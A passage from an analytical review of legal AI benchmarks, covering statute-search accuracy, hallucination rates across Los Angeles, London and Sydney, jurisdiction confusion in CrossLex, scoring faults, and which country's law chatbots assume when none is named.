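The researchers did not correct the commercial tools' scores, because there were too many answers to check. On three sample questions, 7 of STARA's 9 apparent false positives were correct, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw. Correcting Westlaw's score would probably raise it a little. Lexis+ AI's could fall, since it seldom answered yes and would have missed many of the provisions that the department missed. Until someone corrects these scores, the fair comparison is between the uncorrected ones,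 which are 83% for STARA, 64% for Lexis+ AI and 58% for Westlaw.

Many of STARA's 44 misreadings involved old rules that are still printed in the code. For Michigan, it reported a formula that sets weekly benefits at 67% of a person's average after-tax wage. The formula is in the statute, but it applies only to benefit years that began before October 1, 2000. The question's wording didn't make clear whether expired rules counted.

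STARA also missed provisions, and about a third of these misses came from two of the 40 question types. States word those rules very differently, and the keyword filter probably removed some provisions before the model could read them. Other misses are only weak evidence against the tool. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rule on looking for part-time work is in regulations or policy documents, which the department's attorneys consulted but STARA didn't search.

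### When the right statute doesn't give the right answer

A model must find the right provision and then use it to answer the question correctly. Zheng and colleagues drew their housing questions from a 2021 database of eviction laws, in which legal researchers had recorded the answers and the supporting statutes. A model can therefore be tested with no legal text, with the results of a search, and with the correct statute.

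| | No text | Search results | Correct statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 72% | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 70% | 75% |

When given no text, GPT-4o mini did slightly worse than a coin toss. Search reduced its error rate to 28%, but the model still got 22% of the questions wrong when given the correct statute, so a perfect search would have removed only 6 more percentage points of error.

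Searching is also hard because a question and the relevant statute can use different words. One question asks whether the law specifies "rebuttals" for tenants who face eviction, but Alabama's statute uses the terms defences and counterclaims. Zheng and colleagues had a model write out the legal rules that might apply and added them to the query. With these additions, a keyword search found a relevant statute among its first ten results 51% of the time, up from 41%.

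Some of the 22% comes from how the questions were made rather than from misreading. The researchers made many of the yes/no questions by splitting up multiple-choice ones. For example, a question about which landlords a state's eviction law covers became several, including one about landlords of floating homes. Each new question kept the statutes attached to the original, so the "correct" statute for the floating-home question may deal only with mobile homes, leaving the model to guess.

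Hariri and Ho found a similar pattern in a small sample of 30 answers on unemployment law. The search put the right section among the top five results 93% of the time, but the models answered only 77% of those questions correctly. Both tests used models from 2024, and newer models should read statutes better.

### What buyers of commercial tools can find out

Legal publishers began to advertise AI research tools as free of invented citations soon after chatbots had embarrassed lawyers in court. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested this claim with more than 200 questions in *Hallucination-Free?*. In their tests, the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if the source it cited didn't support it. Retrieval does little to prevent the second kind, because a real citation can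 still be irrelevant, like the four that Westlaw's tool gave for Alaska.

Those products have changed since then, but their makers have not always submitted them to newer tests. Vals AI put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialised products and a group of lawyers, according to its *Industry Reports*. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI tools were more accurate overall, but that the lawyers kept an advantage in "complex, multi-jurisdictional reasoning", which a fifty-state survey requires. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent. Vendors that had signed up for legal research as part of an earlier study withdrew when it became a separate study.

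Stanford HAI describes a proposal by Guha, Ho and others to have a neutral public body do this testing, such as the federal standards institute that already tests facial recognition. STARA covers all fifty state codes, but it can't replace a commercial product yet. RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that STARA is in closed testing and that RegLab offers it to policymakers and researchers.

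Like an answer on Vals AI's corporate tax test, a fifty-state survey can be mostly right and still fail as a whole, because it has at least fifty points that must all be right. At 92% accuracy, STARA's corrected score, a survey would have four wrong states on average. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all fifty right would be

$$0.92^{50} \approx 0.015$$

or about one survey in 65. The real share would be higher, because STARA's errors cluster in a few difficult questions and leave others almost free of them. But the user doesn't know in advance which questions are difficult or which four states are wrong. A yes answer with a precise citation takes only minutes to check. A no is much harder to verify, because it has no provision to cite, and somebody has to search that state's code again.

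## The same facts under the laws of different places

A survey of American states can compare statutes directly because many of them cover the same questions in nearly the same words. Statutes from different countries seldom match this closely. Two tests avoid this problem by keeping the facts of a question fixed and changing only the place, which the question always names. *Place Matters* measures how well models know the law of each place. A newer benchmark, CrossLex, also measures whether they confuse the laws of three places with one another.

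### Comparing solutions instead of statutes

Curran and colleagues used functionalism, a method from comparative law, to test models on the law of Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The legal scholar Uwe Kischel, whom they quote, defines it as "the comparison of solutions which different legal orders offer for specific practical problems". A functionalist asks what happens in each place when a landlord keeps a deposit, and accepts whatever kind of rule supplies the answer, rather than looking for California's equivalent of an English housing act. Curran and colleagues decided against testing models on each city's statute books and comparing the error rates, because the three bodies of law differ in size, subject matter and history.

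The test has 100 such problems, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which powered popular chatbots in late 2024. For each problem and place, each model had to answer the question, give a pinpoint citation and summarise the law at that citation. Curran and colleagues asked every question ten times and kept the most common response, which left 900 responses to mark.

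Two of the authors, both lawyers, looked up the citations and compared the cited text with the summaries. They called a summary accurate if it was right in all essential respects. They recorded a minor hallucination if it was right in most essential respects or the citation was slightly off, and a major one if it was worse than that. The prompt also let a model reply that no written law applied, and these replies were labeled "no law".

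The lawyers did not grade the answer to the original question, so a response with the correct 21-day deadline for Los Angeles could count as a hallucination. They did check whether the summary fitted the question and the answer, and found a problem in only 22 of the 900 responses.

### Los Angeles, London and Sydney

The table gives the number of responses with each label. The last two columns show the share of responses labeled as major or minor hallucinations, with and without the "no law" replies in the total.

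| | Accurate | Minor | Major | "No law" | Share of all responses | Share without "no law" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 138 | 64 | 72 | 26 | 45% | 50% |
| London | 105 | 52 | 112 | 31 | 55% | 61% |
| Sydney | 88 | 45 | 138 | 29 | 61% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 134 | 65 | 91 | 10 | 52% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 132 | 60 | 107 | 1 | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65 | 36 | 124 | 75 | 53% | 71% |

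Major hallucinations varied most between places, nearly doubling from Los Angeles to Sydney. GPT-4o made 13 of them in Los Angeles and 40 in London. The differences are too large to be chance when all three models are pooled, but the evidence is weaker for individual models. At the usual 5% level, the differences in major hallucinations were significant for all three models, but the differences in the overall hallucination rate were significant only for Claude.

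### What counts as a hallucination when a model finds no law

Curran and colleagues count "no law" replies as non-hallucinations and keep them in the total. This hardly changes Claude's hallucination rate, since it gave one such reply in 300, but Gemini gave 75. For Los Angeles, Gemini hallucinated in 48 of 100 responses. Leaving out its 25 "no law" replies there raises the rate from 48% to 64% (48 of 75).

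Neither figure is obviously right, because nobody checked whether the "no law" replies were true. Claude named a law for each of the 100 Los Angeles scenarios and summarised 55 of those laws accurately, so it is unlikely that a quarter of the scenarios had no applicable law. If all 25 of Gemini's "no law" replies were wrong, its error rate would be 73%.

Leaving out the "no law" replies doesn't change the ranking of the places, since each place had roughly the same number of them. It does change the ranking of the models, because Gemini looks slightly better than Claude on the published rates but much worse without those replies.

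In an earlier study, *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models from 2023 more than 800,000 questions about US federal court decisions. They also counted an abstention as a non-hallucination, reasoning that a model can't make anything up if it declines to answer. The choice had less effect in their study because abstentions were rare. "I don't know" also differs from "no law applies", which is a statement about the law. A tenant who believes that statement may give up a good claim.

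### The right statute and the wrong section

Only 0.5% of the responses in *Place Matters* named a law that doesn't exist. The models usually picked a real statute and then got the section or its content wrong. In response to a Sydney question about a defendant who flees before a criminal case ends, the model said the court could issue an arrest warrant and cited section 176(1) of a New South Wales act on the administration of sentences. That section lets offenders apply to the Supreme Court after the parole authority has revoked an order. The model recalled a local statute incorrectly and didn't bring in another country's law.

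The worst result concerned the state's Residential Tenancies Act. The models cited it 32 times and made a mistake every time. Curran and colleagues don't say how many of the 32 mistakes were major, but 46 of the 75 responses on Sydney housing were major hallucinations and only 13 were minor ones, so most of them probably were. (The paper's breakdown by subject has the headings for minor and major errors the wrong way round, as its own rates show.)

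A small test from March 2026 suggests that chatbots now handle the same act better. In *AI & tenancy advice*, an article for the Tenants' Union of New South Wales, Ross (2026) put one question to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. In the question, a tenant asks when they have to leave after a landlord who wants to move back in has given them 41 days' notice by text message. All three drew mainly on the state government's web pages and got things "broadly right".

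They still made mistakes that could mislead a tenant. The correct notice period is 60 or 90 days, depending on the length of the current fixed term, but ChatGPT and Copilot gave the impression that it is always 90. Gemini got the periods right but wrongly said that the landlord's evidence had to be a statutory declaration, which none of its sources mentioned. One question is very little evidence, and answering it didn't require a pinpoint citation, which is where the 2024 models mostly failed.

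### Foreign rules in answers about Australia

Ross also warns that AI may mix the law of New South Wales with rules from other states or countries. Queensland's Residential Tenancies Authority gives a similar warning in *Be cautious when using AI to understand tenancy law* (2025) and reports that 42% of respondents to its Instagram poll use AI at least sometimes to interpret the state's tenancy law. Neither page includes an example of such a mix-up.

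In April 2025, the Australian law firm Allens (2025) tested seven model set-ups on 30 questions, asking each question three times, and 23 senior lawyers marked the answers. The prompt told each model to answer as an experienced Australian lawyer "applying Australian law", so errors can't be explained by the model not knowing which country the user meant.

One question was how a court would interpret a patent in light of new gene-editing technology. Nearly all the responses brought in the doctrine of equivalents, which lets a patent owner sue over a product that avoids the exact wording of the patent but does essentially the same thing. The doctrine exists in the United States and Britain, but according to Allens it isn't part of Australian law. Some responses cited made-up Australian cases to support it. In one response, GPT-4o stated that the doctrine doesn't apply in Australia, then used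 it anyway on the ground that a Canadian case "has influenced Australian jurisprudence".

Web search didn't always prevent this. On a contract question set in Parramatta, Sydney, Gemini 2.0 relied mostly on a Canadian legal wiki, and the only primary source it cited was an English judgment from 1962. That citation may be less of a mistake than it looks, because Australian contract law developed from English law and Australian courts still cite English judgments.

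Allens calls the use of foreign law from larger jurisdictions "cross-jurisdiction infection", but doesn't count how many answers contained it. Some of its figures also conflict. For example, it gives Gemini 1.5's average mark for citations as both 1.19 and 0.64 out of 3. The benchmark is good evidence that models import foreign law even when the prompt names the country, but it isn't a reliable measure of how often they do.

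### CrossLex: three places at once

A test can measure confusion between jurisdictions directly by asking about several places in the same question. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this with 6,149 questions on 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. Each issue has seven sets of facts, and the reference answers come from the law of China, California and Germany.

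In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether the minor's guardian ratifies it. In California, the minor can cancel it. In Germany, it may need the consent or later approval of the minor's legal representative.

The benchmark turns sets of facts like this into three tasks:

- In the single task, the question names one place and the model chooses the right conclusion for it.
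- In the joint task, each option gives a conclusion for all three places, and the model chooses the option that has all of them right.
- In the matching task, the model gets a pool of conclusions and assigns one to each place.

Matching tests jurisdiction confusion directly, because a model can recognise all three conclusions and still assign China's to Germany. It may also be unfair on some issues. For example, the Chinese and German rules on the membership have nearly the same effect, so a model that knows both might be able to tell them apart only by their wording.

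| | Single | Joint | Matching, all three right | China | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 91.8% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 89.9% | 94.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% | 78.0% | 88.1% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 47.6% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% | 45.3% | 42.4% | 45.3% |
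| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% | 42.4% | 77.8% | 66.0% |

The last three columns show the model's accuracy for each place in the matching task. Yang and colleagues conclude that models have learned the rules but do not reliably match each one to its legal system.

The near-perfect scores on the single and joint tasks are largely due to how the researchers selected the questions. A language model drafted them, and three others (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) answered them without seeing the answer key. The researchers kept a question only if all three models agreed on the answer and cited suitable law. Two legally trained reviewers then checked each remaining question. This procedure removes many bad questions, but it also removes good ones that any of the three models got wrong. GPT-5.6's score of 99.6% therefore doesn't mean it would be right about German or Californian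 law 99.6% of the time.

### Confused countries or unreadable answers?

The pattern of GPT-5.6's wrong answers suggests that something other than confusion caused its drop from 99.6% to 43.7%. The published percentages all fit a set of 536 matching questions, so the scores for single places and for all three together have the same denominator. GPT-5.6 matched all three places on 234 questions. It got China right on 255, California on 250 and Germany on 272, or 777 correct matches in total. The 234 questions account for 702 of these, which leaves 75 for the 302 questions it failed. It was therefore wrong for every place on at least 227 questions.

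The same calculation for other models gives very different results.

| | Failed matching questions | Wrong for all three places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 302 | at least 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 319 | at least 257 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 388 | at most 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70 | at most 11 |

A model that mixes up countries should still get some matches right, because randomly shuffling three correct conclusions puts at least one in the right place two times out of three. Claude and Llama were often partly right in this way, but GPT-5.6 and Gemini mostly got all the matches right or none.

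The most likely explanation is that the scoring program couldn't parse many of GPT-5.6's and Gemini's responses, for example because they named the conclusions in a format it wasn't written to handle. The citation scores support this: between the joint and matching tasks, GPT-5.6's fell from 39.3 to 18.7 and Gemini's from 49.7 to 24.4, while Claude's barely changed. Confusion about places could also lower a citation score, but both models lost about half of their citation scores and half of their matches, which fits a parsing failure because an unparsed response would get no credit for either.

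How the questions were selected is further evidence. A matching question could enter the benchmark only if GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessors of the two models, agreed on it. It would be strange if more than half of these questions had become too hard for their successors. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to the models' reasoning and don't report how many responses were unreadable.

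If every response with three wrong matches was unreadable, GPT-5.6 got all three places right in 76% to 86% of the rest, which would put it much closer to Claude. This is the most favourable reading, because some of the responses with three wrong matches may have been real mistakes. The results for Claude, Qwen3.7-Max and Llama are better evidence of jurisdiction confusion. Claude made at least one wrong match in 13% of the questions, even though it almost never failed when the question named a single place.

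### Scoring the citations as well

Yang and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model could support its conclusion. Their Grounded Joint score multiplies the mark for each answer by the quality of its citations:

$$GJ = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_n = y_n] \cdot F1_n$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, and the bracket is 1 if the model's answer $\hat{y}_n$ equals the gold answer $y_n$ and 0 if it doesn't. $F1_n$ combines the precision and recall of the model's citations against those in the answer key.

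Suppose the key lists two provisions, and a model reaches the right conclusion but cites one of them along with a provision that isn't in the key. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so the answer earns an F1 of 0.5. If the model had left out the incorrect citation, precision would rise to 1 and the answer would earn 0.67. A wrong conclusion earns 0, even with perfect citations.

On the single task, GPT-5.6 had a Grounded Joint score of 59.8 and Claude Opus 4.8 had 59.6, although both chose almost every conclusion correctly. On the matching task, Claude scored 45.2 and GPT-5.6 scored 16.0. The score is useful because a lawyer can't rely on a conclusion without its source. But some of the lost marks may not reflect real mistakes, because two provisions can often support the same conclusion and a model loses marks for citing one that isn't in the answer key.

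The low citation scores are also hard to reconcile with the selection procedure, which required three models to cite suitable law for every question. Either that check was less strict than the final scoring, or the reviewers changed many of the citations afterwards.

Yang and colleagues built a search system that identified the jurisdiction, then searched only that place's law for texts to give the models. It improved the choice of conclusion in some settings but raised Grounded Joint scores only a little. Training small models on part of the benchmark raised those scores much more. This gain may not carry over to other legal questions, because no set of facts appeared in both training and testing, but the same legal issues could. A trained model could therefore do well by memorising which provisions go with each of the 55 issues.

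### A country that looked difficult because of its accents

A scoring fault of this kind has already produced a false difference between countries. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested models on court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. The tasks, such as naming the type of court or the form of the decision, are the same in each country, but the decisions and their facts differ.

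In Ovcharov's earlier release, the models scored between 0.3% and 74.8% at naming the form of Czech decisions. The scoring program had one label as "usneseni", without an accent, so it marked the correct Czech spelling, "usnesení", as wrong. Five of the seven models used Czech spelling. Ovcharov corrected the error, which brought the scores to between 69.8% and 93.1%, and withdrew the claim that models can't make sense of the Czech labels without examples.

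One remaining formatting problem is that the program reads only the first line of each response. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote several lines for 370 of the 666 Czech decisions and scored 57.8%, well below the rest.

High scores can be misleading too. All nine models scored over 99% at telling two kinds of Dutch document apart, but a keyword search scored 96%, since the name of the document type is usually printed near the top. When Ovcharov masked these names, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, about what guessing would get. Claude Sonnet 5's score hardly changed, but it may have relied on other clues, since the masked text still names the Procurator General's office, where every document of one kind comes from.

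The same task can also test different things in different countries. Models named the type of French court correctly at least 99% of the time, but seven of them did so only 52% to 60% of the time for Polish courts. Two of the three labels in the Polish sample, "common" and "ordinary", look like translations of the same Polish term. A model that recognised every administrative court but couldn't tell those two labels apart would score about 67%. The gap between France and Poland is therefore very weak evidence of how well the models know either country's courts.

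### Why models know the law of some places better

Curran and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data explains much of the difference between their three cities. Earlier research found that language models hallucinate more about things that rarely appear in their training data. A large jurisdiction has more law firms, published guidance and people discussing its rules online. California, for example, has 39 million people, compared with 8 million in New South Wales.

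The best evidence for this comes from Sydney, where some rules are federal and others are set by the state. Of the responses that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies across Australia, 39% were faulty, compared with 100% of those that cited the state's tenancy act. On employment questions, models hallucinated slightly less for Sydney (41%) than for Los Angeles (43%) or London (48%), so they weren't uniformly bad at Australian law. But the two acts also cover different subjects, and housing had the highest hallucination rate in all three cities.

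England and Wales, which share most of their law, have about 60 million people, about 50% more than California, but the models did worse on London than on Los Angeles, so population alone can't explain the results. How much people write about a law probably matters more than how many people live under it. Dahl and colleagues similarly found that, within American case law, models hallucinated least about Supreme Court decisions and most about those of trial courts, which attract far less comment. Part of that gap arose because one task was to name the court that decided a case, and the citation in the question already revealed the court's level. That left one possible answer for the Supreme Court, 13 for the appeal courts and 94 for the trial courts.

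Codification, which gathers the rules on a subject into one organised statute, might also help. The responses about Los Angeles cited 37 different laws, while those about London cited 78. Over half of the Los Angeles responses cited one of four California codes. A family law question in Los Angeles usually falls under the Family Code, while one in London may fall under the Children Act, the Child Support Act or the Matrimonial Causes Act. But the responses about Sydney cited fewer laws than those about London and were wrong more often, and New South Wales has most of its tenancy law in the one act that the models never got right.

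CrossLex gives another reason to doubt that codification is decisive. German private law is highly codified, but several Chinese models did badly on it in the single task. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 95% of the questions on China, 90% on California and only 57% on Germany. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96%, 86% and 73%. Llama 3.3, an American model, scored about the same for all three. This fits the idea that models do best on the material their developers trained them on most, though there are only 77 questions for each place and the Chinese models may just be weaker in German.

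Training data doesn't explain the matching results as easily. Qwen3.7-Max answered all the single-task questions on China correctly, so it had evidently learned the Chinese rules. But in the matching task it assigned many of them wrongly and did worse on China than on the other two places.

The questions in *Place Matters* may favour Los Angeles. They come from a Reddit forum whose users are mostly American, and removing the place names doesn't change which problems people posted. The models may also have seen the original posts in training, along with replies that cite American law. An easy check would be to start from posts on a British or Australian forum.

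Companies that sell legal AI have noticed differences between places too. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2026), which announces new tasks for Britain, Australia and Spain, reports that models can perform worse in "more localized settings", but publishes no scores by country. To separate the possible causes, researchers would need a model with public training data, so that they could count how often each statute appears in that data. Curran and colleagues could not do this because the developers of the three models they used keep the training data secret.

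## Which country's rules a chatbot assumes when none is named

The questions in *Place Matters* and CrossLex always name the place. People who ask about their own taxes or rent often leave it out because it seems too obvious to mention. The chatbot can then ask which place they mean, answer in general terms, or assume a country.

### American tax advice in Ontario

CanadianSME's *AI Mistakes Accountants Are Fixing This Tax Season* describes a chatbot that answered for the wrong country. A business owner came to Darren Lewis, an accountant in Oakville, Ontario, convinced that a tax planning technique would work. The owner showed Lewis the prompt and the AI tool's reply, which was clearly about American tax rules. The technique would not have applied to a Canadian resident and could have caused problems with the tax return.

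This is one accountant's story about one client, and it omits the tool, the wording of the prompt and the technique. The article comes from Dext, a bookkeeping software company that promotes its own AI product on the same page. In Dext's survey of 500 Canadian accountants and bookkeepers, 76% said their clients use public AI tools for tax advice. Balakrishnan (2026), in *Accountants are swamped with AI tax slop*, reports that most of the errors they saw involved things like business expenses and payroll. Neither article reports how often the tools gave another country's rules.

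The problem has existed since the early chatbots. The Open University put six questions typical of its free law clinic to four chatbots, including the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT. The chatbots' first answers often relied on American law, often without making this clear.

### Sixty topics without a country

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) measured the default jurisdiction, the country whose rules a model uses when the question names none. They wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as taxes, employment, benefits, health care and the courts, without naming any countries, statutes or agencies. Each prompt had an English and a Chinese version.

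Four of the seven models came from American developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered every prompt under three conditions: with no added system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), with an instruction there to be helpful, direct and concise, and with an instruction there to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator labelled each of the 2,520 replies by the country whose rules it mainly used.

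One of the prompts was "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". These are examples of replies that would get each label:

| Label | Reply |
|---|---|
| US | Describes state programmes under a federal scheme |
| China | Explains benefits under China's Social Insurance Law |
| Other | Explains the benefits that Germany's Federal Employment Agency pays |
| Multiple | Compares the American and German rules without settling on either |
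| Generic | Says that contributions fund temporary payments to people who lose their jobs |
| None | Refuses to answer or goes off topic |

Wang and Suresh give the same label to a reply that opens with "In the United States" and to one that presents American rules as if they applied everywhere, although only the second is likely to mislead a Canadian. They regard asking which country the user means as a cautious response, but they have no label for it. Their results therefore show which country the models assumed, but not how often the models left that assumption unstated or asked the user instead.

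### American rules in English, Chinese rules in Chinese

The table gives the share of replies with each label, leaving out the "helpful" condition.

| Condition | Developers | Language | US | China | Other | Multiple | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | American | English | 29.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| | American | Chinese | 0.8% | 42.9% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 48.8% |
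| | Chinese | English | 16.1% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 61.1% | 13.3% |
| | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1% | 61.7% | 0.6% | 18.9% | 17.8% |
| Single answer | American | English | 69.6% | 0.8% | 21.2% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| | American | Chinese | 0.0% | 58.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 39.6% |
| | Chinese | English | 81.1% | 0.6% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6% | 46.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 47.2% |

With no added prompt, the American models used US rules in 29.2% of their English replies and Chinese rules in 42.9% of their Chinese replies. Telling them to be helpful changed these shares by less than two percentage points. When all seven models had to give a single answer, they used US rules in 74.5% of English replies and Chinese rules in 53.3% of Chinese replies.

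The language of the prompt had far more effect than the developer's country on which country's rules a model assumed. The Chinese models used US rules more often than Chinese ones when they answered in English. In the single-answer condition, they used US rules even more often than the American models did.

With no added prompt, about 72% of English replies compared several countries or stayed general, so most users outside the United States would not have received American rules as the answer. They would hardly ever have received their own country's rules either, since only 5 of the 420 English replies relied on the law of a single country other than the United States or China.

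The single-answer condition shows which country a model picks when it has to give one answer, but it is a poor guide to ordinary use. It also didn't make every model more likely to pick a country. When the Chinese models answered in Chinese, the share of replies based on one country fell from 63% to 53%, and generic replies became much more common. This may be because a single answer can be a short definition, which doesn't require choosing a country.

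### Measuring the language gap

Wang and Suresh define a language gap as the difference between two proportions. For Chinese rules, it is the share of Chinese replies that use them minus the share of English replies that do:

$$\Delta_{\text{China}} = p_{\text{China}}(\text{Chinese prompt}) - p_{\text{China}}(\text{English prompt})$$

For the American models with no added prompt, this gap is 42.9% − 0.4%, or 42.5 percentage points. The gap for US rules is the share of English replies that assume them minus the share of Chinese replies that do, about 28 points. A gap of zero would mean the language made no difference.

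Both gaps were positive for all seven models in all three conditions, but their sizes differed greatly. Wang and Suresh report how the average gap changes when they leave out one model at a time, which makes it possible to work out the extremes. The four American models have an average China gap of 42.5 points with no added prompt. Leaving out one of them raises the average to 54.4, so that model's own gap must be

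$$4 \times 42.5 - 3 \times 54.4 = 6.8$$

or about 7 points. The same calculation gives about 70 points for the model with the largest gap. In the single-answer condition, the smallest China gap among the American models comes down to one prompt out of 60. The claim that the pattern held in every model is true, but at least one American model barely showed it for Chinese rules in that condition. The gap for US rules was much more even, ranging from 53 to 78 points across the same four models.

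### Is the language really the cause?

Labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain gaps this large. A second person relabelled 150 of the replies and agreed with the main annotator on 125, for a kappa of 0.78. But both could see which language a reply was in, and the instructions let them infer a country from terminology alone. They may therefore have labelled some general replies in Chinese as being about China because the replies used China's official terms.

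The wording of the prompts is a bigger problem. Two of the English prompts use the American spelling "labor". Canada calls its scheme Employment Insurance, so a Canadian would be less likely to ask about "unemployment insurance". The Chinese prompts are in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. Some of the models' assumptions may therefore be reasonable guesses from spelling and vocabulary. Repeating the test with British spelling and traditional characters would show how much these clues matter.

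Wang and Suresh don't claim to have isolated the effect of language, noting that companies may add hidden instructions to models accessed over the internet, for example to adapt answers to a region. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers ran three of the models on their own machines and found the same pattern. Llama used US rules in 49% of its English replies and 2% of its Chinese ones, averaged over the three conditions.

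Language seems to matter much less when the question names the law. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three models in English and Arabic about the European Union's data protection regulation and Saudi Arabia's data protection law. Accuracy differed by 5 to 11 points between the languages, and the more accurate language varied by model. The samples were small and the languages differ from those in the audit, but the result fits the idea that language mainly affects which country a model assumes.

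### Questions that people really asked

The audit's prompts are worded like encyclopaedia titles, which encourages a general answer. Somebody who has just lost a job is more likely to ask how long they have to claim, and may mention a currency or local office that reveals the country. The models' assumptions could cause more or less trouble with such questions.

*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real English queries from chatbot users. One criterion was whether a reply defaulted to American institutions, laws or dollar amounts when nothing in the query pointed to the United States. A reply passed if it clearly said that the information was American, so this test comes closer to measuring hidden assumptions. In one example, a user asks whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, and the reply lists the IRS, the Department of Agriculture and county assessors'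 offices.

The table shows how often replies to factual queries failed. The rates for queries that needed judgement or advice were similar.

| | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 9.1% |

These percentages include many queries on health, relationships and other subjects where national rules seldom matter, so the rates for tax and legal questions are probably higher. Search doubled Claude's failure rate, perhaps because it led the model to American websites. Ceron and colleagues report no significant effect of search on Claude's failure rate, but their statistical test could only have detected a decrease.

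The exact rates are uncertain because people disagree about what counts as an American assumption. Agreement between two of the researchers on this criterion had a kappa of only 0.28, and 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements. The model judge was GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model from the same family as the one that did best.

### Do chatbots ask where the user is?

None of these tests measures how often a chatbot asks for the location. Wang and Suresh could measure this with fairly little work by relabelling the replies they already have.

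The closest evidence comes from questions that omit facts other than the country. *LexPilot* (2026) gave models incomplete questions about Chinese civil cases and told them to ask for clarification, because they might otherwise have gone straight to a verdict. A model passed if, within two rounds, it asked at least one relevant question that could be answered from the facts of the case. Claude Opus 5 did best but still failed in 25.83% of consultations. Asking for a country is much easier than working out which detail of a dispute is missing, so the main difficulty with location is probably recognising when to ask.

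### Asking, stating the scope or comparing countries

Wang and Suresh suggest that a chatbot should ask for the location when the answer depends on it. If it has to answer first, it should say at the start which country's rules it is using, or briefly compare several countries. They didn't test whether any of this helps users.

A chatbot can ask which country the user means, but people get tired of answering questions. If its default country is right for nine users in ten, asking everybody means asking ten questions for each wrong assumption it avoids. That is worthwhile when a wrong answer could make somebody miss a deadline for claiming benefits, but harder to justify when the user only wants to know what income tax is. The default is also more reliable in some languages than in others. Most people who write in simplified Chinese live in mainland China, while English is the everyday language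 of many countries with different laws.

A chatbot can say which country's rules its answer covers in a few words, but it has to do so explicitly. Lewis could see at once that the reply his client received was about American tax, but the client had not noticed. A comparison of several countries' rules is longer and may still leave out the user's country. For example, a Canadian gains little from reading about unemployment benefits in the United States, Germany and China.

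Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose a compromise that seems better than any of these alone. The chatbot answers the part that doesn't depend on the jurisdiction and asks only about the rest. For example, it could explain the general steps for filing a claim, then say that it needs the jurisdiction to give the deadline. Under their scoring scheme, a reply that states an unsupported deadline as settled law gets no credit for how it handled the missing information. A reply that asks a useful question but also claims too much gets limited credit. They have tried the scheme only on 18 answers they wrote themselves, so their results aren't yet evidence about real chatbots.

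A chatbot also has to ask for the right place. Knowing the country is not always enough. In the United States, the deadline for returning a tenant's deposit depends on the state, and in the United Kingdom, Which? advises people to specify whether they mean the law of England and Wales or that of Scotland. The user's current location can also be the wrong one, for instance when somebody living in Germany asks about a pension from China. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and Huang, 2025) describes a system that makes users select their location before it asks about other missing facts. Asking which place's rules they need would avoid confusing where they are with which law applies, and a chatbot that remembered the answer would rarely have to ask again.

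Naming the country helps only if the model knows that country's law. When Alrajeh asked directly which article covered a given matter, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time for the European regulation but only 7% to 40% for the Saudi law. A Saudi company that names its country would therefore still get the wrong article more often than not, at least from these free models without search.

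## German statutes before and after amendment: testing for outdated law

A model can find the right section of the right German statute and still answer wrongly because it uses a version that was not in force when the events happened. Prior and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested for this error with 312 questions, each with an answer that depends on an amendment to a German statute.

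### Two ways to apply the wrong version

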